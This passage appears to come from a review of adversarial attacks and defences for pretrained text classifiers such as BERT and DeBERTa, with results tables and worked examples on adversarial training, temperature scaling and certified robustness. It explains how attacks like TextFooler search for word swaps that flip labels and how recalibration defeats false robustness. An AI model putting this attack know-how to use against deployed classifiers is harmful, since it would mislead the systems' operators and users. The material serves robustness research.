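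In the same paper, adding a retention term without adversarial training raised RoBERTa's clean accuracy on IMDB by only about 0.3 points, so whatever ordinary fine-tuning erases seems to matter little for classifying unaltered reviews. The paper doesn't report whether this version was harder to attack, which would have tested more directly whether fine-tuning destroys robustness.

### Training on attacked texts

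Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested whether training on attacks that take little computation can make a classifier more robust to realistic ones. They trained DistilBERT for one pass on original texts and four on texts altered by either TextFooler or DeepWordBug. DeepWordBug changes single characters, as in "pKorly executed comedy". A proofreading program flagged 87.4% of the DeepWordBug texts that fooled the model and 7.3% of the TextFooler texts that did. The results below are for Rotten Tomatoes.

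| Training | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.68% | 5.49% | 12.22% |
| DeepWordBug texts | 83.40% | 9.34% | 19.57% |
| TextFooler texts | 80.49% | 17.72% | 27.51% |

Training on TextFooler's texts helped at least as much against PWWS as against TextFooler, although PWWS takes its synonyms from a different source. Training on misspellings helped about half as much against PWWS and a third as much against TextFooler, and training for 20 passes instead of 5 didn't close the gap. In DistilBERT's last layer, the misspelled texts were clustered more tightly than TextFooler's, so training on them probably left many of the model's weak spots unfixed.

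On Rotten Tomatoes, the TextFooler-trained model lost 3.2 points of clean accuracy, or 34 of 1,066 reviews, although the paper calls the effect on clean accuracy negligible. The robustness gap narrowed by 15.4 points, but about a fifth of that narrowing came from the drop in clean accuracy.

Adding attacked texts to the training set doesn't always make a model more robust. When Formento and colleagues attacked a tenth of the MR training set once with TextFooler and added the results, RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 12.0% to 21.4%, but BERT's fell from 13.8% to 11.8%. Their own method, SemRoDe, uses the same texts to add a penalty for the distance between the original texts' vectors as a group and the altered texts' vectors as a group, so the model learns to represent both groups alike. The table shows BERT's results on MR when the altered training texts came from each of four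 attacks.

| Attack used in training | Clean | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 21.2% | 32.6% | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| PWWS | 86.0% | 37.0% | 45.8% | 38.2% | 28.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 85.8% | 38.2% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.8% | 37.8% | 44.6% | 39.0% | 28.6% |
| TextBugger | 85.8% | 37.4% | 47.6% | 39.4% | 28.8% |

The choice of training attack hardly mattered. BERT trained on PWWS texts was almost as accurate under TextFooler as BERT trained on TextFooler texts. With TextFooler training, the gap between BERT's clean accuracy and its accuracy under TextFooler narrowed from 72.2 points to 46.8, and a drop in clean accuracy accounted for only 0.2 points of that change. This result is much stronger evidence than the FreeLB results against a necessary trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because the gain in robustness is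 large. RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler rose even more, from 12.0% to 54.8%, and its clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues object that training on attacked texts leaks information about the attack. Different attacks share resources such as lists of replacement words, so a model's success against one attack may partly reflect its familiarity with another. When they added TextFooler's texts to their own training method, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 rose from 16.1% to 52.5%. The extra texts evidently helped far more than their refinements to PGD.

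Because the four attacks in Formento and colleagues' experiment took their replacement words from different sources, a shared list can't explain all of the transfer. But all four replace important words one at a time, so the results don't show how SemRoDe would do against paraphrases.

### Translation as a defence, and the cost on other reviews

Training on reworded texts can make a model more robust even if the texts were not chosen to fool it. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared seven defences for BERT, including back-translation, which translates a review into another language and back. They measured the success rates of four attacks: TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO, another word-substitution attack. The table gives the average of the four.

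| Training | Clean, MR | Attack success, MR | Clean, IMDB | Attack success, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.27% | 62.0% | 93.49% | 63.8% |
| A2T texts | 83.58% | 56.1% | 92.59% | 59.5% |
| BERT-Attack texts | 84.61% | 56.1% | 92.63% | 52.6% |
| Back-translated texts | 84.96% | 56.5% | 93.44% | 41.6% |
| PGD | 86.59% | 60.5% | 93.80% | 66.2% |

The paper concludes that training on attacked texts gives the best robustness, but on IMDB back-translation did better than every other method and barely reduced clean accuracy, probably because long reviews allow more varied translations. On MR, back-translation did about as well as training on attacked texts. If the attack success rates count only initially correct predictions, back-translation raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB from about 18% to 51%.

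The averages don't show how much PGD's effect differed by attack. On MR, it lowered A2T's success rate from 33.8% to 20.9% but raised TextFooler's from 82.1% to 87.8%, so testing only against A2T would have made PGD look much more robust than it was. Training on gradient-based shifts may make the model's gradients less useful to A2T, while TextFooler doesn't need gradients.

A defence can also reduce accuracy more on other datasets than on the one used for training. The classifier trained on MR with BERT-Attack's texts lost only 0.7 points on MR, but its accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 87.1% to 80.4%. PGD raised accuracy on Yelp to 88.2%. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that attacked texts sometimes no longer match their original label, so the model learns from mislabelled examples. The human checks of altered reviews make this plausible, especially for attacks that use BERT to generate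 replacements. Back-translation did not cause a similar drop, possibly because it takes the whole sentence into account.

### Computing time

The table compares each method's training time with that of ordinary fine-tuning in the same study. For methods that create altered texts in advance, the MR figure includes the time spent creating them.

| Method | Study and dataset | Time relative to ordinary fine-tuning |
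|---|---|---|
| Flooding-X | Wang and Lin, SST-2 | 1.2 |
| FreeLB | Wang and Lin, SST-2 | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | Wang and Lin, SST-2 | 4.2 |
| PGD | Wang and Lin, SST-2 | 6.3 |
| PGD | Altinisik and colleagues, IMDB | 2.0 |
| Back-translation | Altinisik and colleagues, IMDB | 2.7 |
| A2T texts | Altinisik and colleagues, IMDB | 20.3 |
| SemRoDe | Formento and colleagues, MR | 3.4 |
| FreeLB++ | Formento and colleagues, MR | 12.7 |

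PGD's two figures differ partly because the first study used five steps and the second used three. Running attacks throughout training is the slowest option. TextFooler needed about 0.7 seconds per text in Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues' experiments. At that rate, the attacks alone would add about an hour and 40 minutes to each pass over the 8,530 training snippets in MR. SemRoDe avoids most of this time by attacking only a tenth of the texts, and only once.

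The slowest training methods aren't the most effective. FreeLB++ took almost four times as long as SemRoDe, but BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 16.4% with FreeLB++ and 39.0% with SemRoDe. Even a twentyfold increase in training time is practical for a model as small as BERT, since ordinary fine-tuning takes an hour or two. RIFT took about 10 hours to train on IMDB with one Nvidia A100 processor. Training time matters more when a developer has to try many settings or train a much larger model.

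### Bangla sentiment and small trainable modules

In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to five models that classify Bangla text as positive, negative or neutral. They trained each model with paraphrases, with back-translations, or with altered texts from all their attacks. The figures are attack success rates after training, averaged over the models and four datasets.

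| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

Combining the attacks in training gave the lowest attack success rates, but the differences are small and come from a single training run per model. The study reports no success rates for the same models without a defence, so it can't show how much adversarial training helped. No one checked whether the altered texts kept their sentiment. This matters most for BAE, because English readers did little better than guessing on short reviews it had altered.

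The choice of pretrained model made a bigger difference. TextFooler succeeded 20.6% of the time against MuRIL, which was pretrained on several Indian languages, and 39.6% against BanglishBERT. BanglishBERT and BanglaBERT, the two easiest models to fool, were pretrained in the same way as ELECTRA. This weakens Qin and colleagues' suggestion that ELECTRA's pretraining makes classifiers robust, although the models differ in other respects.

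In *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026), Cohen, Simai and Shaham combined adversarial training with methods that update only a small share of a model's weights. They tested LoRA, which trains small added matrices; BitFit, which trains only the bias terms; and adapters, which are small extra layers. After three passes of ordinary training, each update used word vectors shifted one small step in the direction that raises the loss.

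The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when adversarial training is added to the fine-tuning of DeBERTa on a small part of Banking77, a dataset of questions from bank customers.

| What training updates | Unaltered text | Words replaced | Words deleted | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | +23.6 | +18.8 | +18.7 | +17.1 |
| BitFit | +16.0 | +11.2 | +12.8 | +11.3 |
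| Adapters | +13.3 | +9.4 | +9.8 | +6.2 |
| All weights | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a small number of trainable weights makes the adversarial signal more focused. A simpler possibility is that the small modules had not learned the task well from so few examples. If LoRA gained 23.6 points, it can't have been more than 76.4% accurate beforehand, so almost any extra training signal might have helped it.

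The gains were also larger on unaltered text than on altered text in every row. For LoRA, the gap between unaltered text and text with swapped words widened by 6.5 points, though accuracy rose on both. Adversarial training thus mainly taught these models the task. The word changes were random, so the experiment does not show whether LoRA with adversarial training would resist a targeted attack such as TextFooler.

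## Whether the gains survive stronger tests and proofs

An attack can fail because no permitted rewording fools the classifier, or because the search missed one that does. Accuracy under attack counts both cases the same way, so a training method can raise it without removing a single adversarial example. Researchers can guard against this by using a stronger search. They can also skip the search and try to prove that no permitted rewording changes the classifier's label.

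### How extreme confidence hides the signal

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced a false robustness gain in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They fine-tuned DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes in the usual way, then changed only the last step, which turns the two labels' scores into probabilities. Clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%, but accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.82% to 54.35%.

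The change consists of dividing both scores by a number T, called the temperature. If g is the predicted label's lead over the other label, then

probability of the predicted label = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

Dividing both scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger, so the rescaled classifier gives every text the same label as the original did. It therefore misclassifies the same altered texts.

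The change is in how much the attacker can see. TextFooler ranks words by how far the probability falls when it deletes each one. The table shows this for the review about "impossibly contrived situations", but the leads in it are invented.

| | Lead | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 4.0 | 0.982 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Without "contrived" | 1.5 | 0.818 | 1 − 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
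| Without "totally" | 3.5 | 0.971 | 1 − 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

At T = 1, "contrived" has an importance of 0.164 and "totally" 0.011. At T = 0.1, the importance of "contrived" is only 0.0000003. Software usually stores probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which are about 0.00000006 apart just below 1, so this importance is still large enough to detect. But the probabilities for the whole review and for the review without "totally" both round to exactly 1, so "totally" has an importance of zero, like every other minor word.

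The same thing happens when the attack tries synonyms. A replacement that cuts the lead from 4 to 3 looks useless, so a greedy search can't combine several small steps to flip the prediction.

Raina and colleagues compared TextFooler's word rankings for the ordinary and the overconfident DeBERTa. The average rank correlation was 0.29, where 1 means the same order. A difference this large is enough to severely weaken the attack, since Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler does far less damage when it picks words at random.

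Rescaling had a similar effect on other models. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.01% to 53.63% for RoBERTa and from 21.01% to 45.84% for BERT. But DeBERTa gained only 6 points against BAE. BAE may more often flip a label with a single word, which the attack can detect at any temperature.

### Recalibrating before the attack

An attacker who can see the scores can undo the rescaling. Raina and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the correct labels in a set of reviews the highest overall probability. This is a standard way to improve calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They ran TextFooler on the recalibrated model and submitted the altered reviews to the original model. DeBERTa's accuracy fell back to 17.82%, erasing the entire 36.5-point gain.

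Developers can also create this illusion by accident. Some training methods normalise gradients, scaling every update to a fixed length. Updates normally shrink as the model becomes confident about its training texts, but normalisation presumably keeps pushing the scores apart after that point. The table gives DeBERTa's results on Rotten Tomatoes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextFooler, recalibrated |
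|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96% | 17.82% | 17.80% |
| Ordinary, normalised gradients | 88.56% | 47.22% | 18.79% |
| PGD | 88.24% | 19.92% | 19.90% |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 88.59% | 58.02% | 17.73% |

Adversarial training with PGD and normalised gradients appears to triple DeBERTa's accuracy under attack, but the gain disappears after recalibration. Without normalisation, PGD raises accuracy by only about 2 points, and that gain remains after recalibration. The small gains from ordinary adversarial training therefore don't seem to come from overconfidence, at least in this experiment.

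Two other checks proved less reliable. The team altered reviews to fool an ordinary DeBERTa, then gave them to one trained with another method that normalises gradients. It classified 52.47% correctly, compared with 18.36% under a recalibrated attack, so the first test alone would have greatly overstated its robustness. Recalibration can fail too if the model is extremely underconfident. For a DeBERTa whose probabilities were all close to 50%, the usual calibration method barely lowered accuracy under DeepWordBug, the character attack, so the team had to search directly for the temperature that lowered it most.

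Overconfidence may still hinder a real attacker. If a web service returns only rounded probabilities and they all read 1.00, the attacker can't recover the underlying scores. This protection depends on hiding the scores, though, and the classifier still mislabels the same reworded reviews.

### Raising the temperature during training

Raina and colleagues also tried using a high temperature during training, hoping to build a real advantage into the weights. At T = 10, a lead of 3 counts as only 0.3, which gives the correct label a probability of 57%. To reach 95%, the model has to widen the lead to about 30. The wider lead helps if a synonym swap still moves the scores by the same amount as before, but not if those shifts also become ten times larger.

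After training, the temperature returns to 1, and the top class's wide lead in score makes the model extremely confident. Temperature training can therefore also make robustness appear to improve when it hasn't.

A DeBERTa model trained at T = 200 had 56.62% accuracy under TextFooler before recalibration and 26.83% after it. The comparable model trained at T = 1 had 18.79% after recalibration. Only 8.0 points of the apparent 37.8-point gain remained, and clean accuracy fell by 1.0 point. The remaining gain is uncertain because accuracy under attack had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over three training runs.

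For BERT, training at T = 100 raised recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 21.01% to 27.12% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points. RoBERTa's recalibrated accuracy rose from 17.01% to 23.20%, with no change in clean accuracy. These gains are probably real, but BERT's robustness gap was still 57.6 points.

Temperature training doesn't always help. On the full AG News dataset, training at a temperature of 20 lowered DeBERTa's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 29.46% to 23.50%. With only 10,000 training texts, it raised accuracy from 32.33% to 38.33%. The team doesn't know why the full dataset gave the opposite result.

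### The best results in the 2025 benchmark

Temperature training gave by far the highest accuracy under attack in Wang and Lin's benchmark. The table shows clean accuracy on SST-2, then accuracy under TextFooler.

| Training | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.54%, 6.59% | 93.79%, 7.80% | 95.22%, 8.57% |
| Label smoothing | 91.76%, 12.25% | 94.34%, 11.64% | 95.22%, 22.24% |
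| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.21%, 15.54% | 94.51%, 23.50% | 95.55%, 15.76% |
| Temperature of 10 | 91.71%, 41.63% | 94.67%, 45.63% | 95.66%, 55.02% |
| Varying temperature | 91.76%, 43.27% | 94.78%, 48.93% | 95.55%, 56.07% |

The last row is Wang and Lin's own variant, which raises the temperature when the model is uncertain:

T = 10 + 0.5 × H

H is the entropy of the two probabilities, a measure of uncertainty that can't exceed 0.69 for two labels, so the temperature varies between 10 and 10.35. Such a small change is unlikely to matter much, and BERT's extra 1.6 points are only about one standard error.

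As reported, the best result narrows BERT's robustness gap from 85.0 points to 48.5 with no loss of clean accuracy. But Wang and Lin don't report recalibrating the models before the attacks, although they cite the 2024 warning. The 43.27% accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit, and it could be much lower if the models were recalibrated first.

The two studies can be roughly checked against each other because both trained all three models on Rotten Tomatoes at T = 10 and attacked them with TextFooler. Each cell gives accuracy under attack, first without and then with temperature training.

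| Model | Raina and colleagues, recalibrated | Wang and Lin |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 21.01% → 25.88% | 3.94% → 35.27% |
| RoBERTa | 17.01% → 21.96% | 6.75% → 42.40% |
| DeBERTa | 18.79% → 23.23% | 9.94% → 47.84% |

The gains are 4 to 5 points with recalibration and 31 to 38 without it. The studies also differ in some other way, because their results for undefended models are up to 17 points apart. Recalibration is still the most obvious explanation for the large difference in gains. If about a fifth of BERT's gain on SST-2 survived, as it did for DeBERTa at T = 200, its accuracy under TextFooler would be about 14% rather than 43%.

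The number of queries also suggests that temperature training disrupts the attack's search. On SST-2, RoBERTa kept 52.50% accuracy under TextBugger after adversarial label smoothing and 56.84% after temperature training. These accuracies are close, but the attack averaged 49 queries per text against the first model and 102 against the second. An attack would need more queries if it tried words in a nearly random order, but it might also need more if the classifier were really harder to fool. Only a recalibrated attack could tell these explanations apart.

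Label smoothing raises less suspicion because it discourages extreme confidence. It moves part of the target probability from the correct label to the other label, so with two labels and a smoothing coefficient of 0.2, the targets are 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. Wang and Lin tried coefficients from 0.1 to 0.5.

Ordinary smoothing raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by 5.7 points, and adversarial smoothing raised it by 9.0. Both changed clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points, and training took 1.1 to 1.2 times as long as standard fine-tuning. Ordinary smoothing did better than adversarial smoothing for DeBERTa on SST-2 and for BERT on MR, so neither is clearly superior. Flooding-X also limits confidence but made RoBERTa easier to attack on SST-2, so lower confidence can't be the whole reason smoothing helps.

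### Calculating with ranges

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set alters a prediction. A classifier's robustness is at least the share of reviews it labels correctly with a certificate, and at most its accuracy under attack. A classifier's extreme confidence can't produce a false certificate, because the proof doesn't depend on a search for a successful attack.

In 2019, Jia and colleagues obtained certificates by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. For each word in a review, they found the lowest and highest value of each coordinate across the vectors of all permitted replacements. They then computed the range of each layer's outputs from the ranges of its inputs.

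Suppose a classifier's score is 2a − b, where a lies between 0.5 and 0.8 and b between 0.1 and 0.4. The lowest score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the highest is 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5. If scores above zero mean "positive", the label is positive for every combination of replacements, and there is no need to check them one by one.

The ranges are often too wide because the method ignores how numbers depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives a range from −1 to 1. The extra width can build up from layer to layer until the final range includes both labels. An ordinary CNN kept 7.9% accuracy on IMDB under a genetic attack, but the method could certify only 0.1% of the reviews.

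Jia and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep its ranges narrow:

loss = (1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × highest loss the ranges allow

The weight κ starts at zero and grows during training. The table shows the results for 1,000 IMDB reviews.

| Model and training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| CNN, with randomly reworded reviews added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
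| CNN, trained on ranges | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| LSTM, trained on ranges | 63.0% | 64.7% |

For the CNN trained on ranges, the two limits are less than a point apart, so we know almost exactly how robust it is to these substitutions. Its clean accuracy was 81%, compared with 89% after ordinary training. The gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under the genetic attack shrank from about 81 points to 6, and 8 points of that reduction came from lower clean accuracy.

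The attack still succeeded mostly on borderline reviews. The CNN had been more than 70% confident in the original label for only 14% of them, compared with 92% for the ordinary CNN.

The certificate covers attacks that change any or all words in a review at once, but only if each replacement is a near neighbour on a fixed list, so it doesn't cover other synonyms. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours on the same reviews.

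These results are for small, seven-year-old networks. The LSTM did worse than the CNN, which Jia and colleagues attribute partly to the ranges becoming wider than necessary over long chains of calculation. BERT has twelve layers of attention, which multiplies uncertain quantities together, so the same method would probably produce very wide ranges for it.

### Limiting slope and curvature

Newer work bounds how quickly a network's output can change. *S-GBT*, from June 2026, uses the fact that if each input number j moves by δⱼ, the output can change by at most

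Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

M limits the slope of the output, and T limits its curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. For a single input number that moves by 2, a slope of at most 0.5 and a curvature of at most 0.2 limit the change in output to 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. If the predicted label leads by more than 1.4, the move can't change the label. Training penalizes large values of M and T.

The paper tests the method on a CNN and a BiLSTM. On IMDB, the method lowered clean accuracy from 89.7% to 79.4% for the CNN and from 89.1% to 88.4% for the BiLSTM. The paper's "certified robust accuracy" is the share of correct predictions that survive an attack, not the share of reviews for which robustness is proved.

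Under PWWS, the BiLSTM kept 86.1% of its correct predictions, compared with 0.2% after ordinary training. Multiplying by its clean accuracy gives 76.1% accuracy under attack. The CNN kept 80.3%, which gives 63.8% accuracy under attack. The BiLSTM result is very good for a loss of 0.7 points of clean accuracy. But it comes from attacks, and the penalty flattens the output they rely on, which may have disrupted their search. The result therefore needs the same check for a disrupted search as temperature training does.

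The formulas also cover only part of each classifier. They describe a single time step of the BiLSTM and stop before the final layer of the CNN. To certify a review, someone would have to track the possible change through all the remaining calculations.

### Voting over altered copies

Another kind of certificate treats the classifier as a black box. The method makes many copies of a review, hides random words in each, and takes a majority vote over the predicted labels. A changed word can affect only the copies in which it is visible.

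A ten-word review has 45 possible copies that each show only two of its words. If the classifier labels 40 of them positive, changing one word can flip at most 9 votes, because each word is visible in 9 copies, and this leaves at least 31 positive votes. Changing two words affects 17 copies and leaves at least 23 positive votes, still a majority of 45. Changing three affects 24 copies and could overturn the majority. The positive label is therefore certified against any two changes, whatever the new words are.

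For a review of n words, copies that show s of them and an attacker who changes d words, the share of copies affected is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With two labels, the vote is safe if the winning share minus Δ is above one half.

The guarantee gets stronger as each copy shows fewer words, but the classifier then has fewer words to base its prediction on. If each copy showed five of the ten words, changing one word would affect half of the copies, so even a unanimous vote would not guarantee that the prediction stays the same.

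Long reviews have too many copies to classify them all. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) sample 1,000 copies per text and allow for sampling error, so their guarantee holds with 95% confidence rather than certainty. They also try to keep the copies readable. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The method then replaces the hidden words with synonyms instead of leaving blanks, and discards copies whose meaning has changed.

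The tests used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old by then. On SST-2, the method certified predictions against an average of 1.58 changed words, compared with 1.24 for RanMASK, an earlier method that leaves blanks. On the longer texts of AG News, the averages were 3.51 and 2.78. These counts refer to the shortened text, so they don't cover changes that affect which words the language model keeps. For comparison, TextFooler replaced about three words in an average MR snippet when it attacked BERT in 2019.

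Filling the blanks with synonyms also seems to weaken the proof. The proof assumes that if all the changed words are hidden, the copy of the attacked text is identical to the copy of the original. This is true when the words are left blank, but the software chooses a synonym based on the hidden word, and "thoughtful" and "polite" have different synonyms. The two copies could then differ, and an attacker could flip more votes than the formula allows.

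The published clean accuracy comes from separate tests on Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On SST-2, clean accuracy was 91.0% with the new method and 84.2% with RanMASK, so filling the blanks evidently helps the classifier. TextBugger attacks succeeded 41.3% of the time against the new method and 52.3% against RanMASK. Wang and colleagues give no results for Vicuna without a defence, so we can't tell how much the voting lowered clean accuracy.

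None of these three studies certifies BERT or RoBERTa. Voting would be the easiest of the methods to apply to them, because it needs only the predicted labels, and a model of BERT's size can classify a short sentence a thousand times with little computation. The model would first have to learn to classify reviews with most of their words missing. One would then have to compare the accuracy of its vote, rather than its accuracy on intact reviews, with the 91% to 93% that BERT usually reaches on SST-2.
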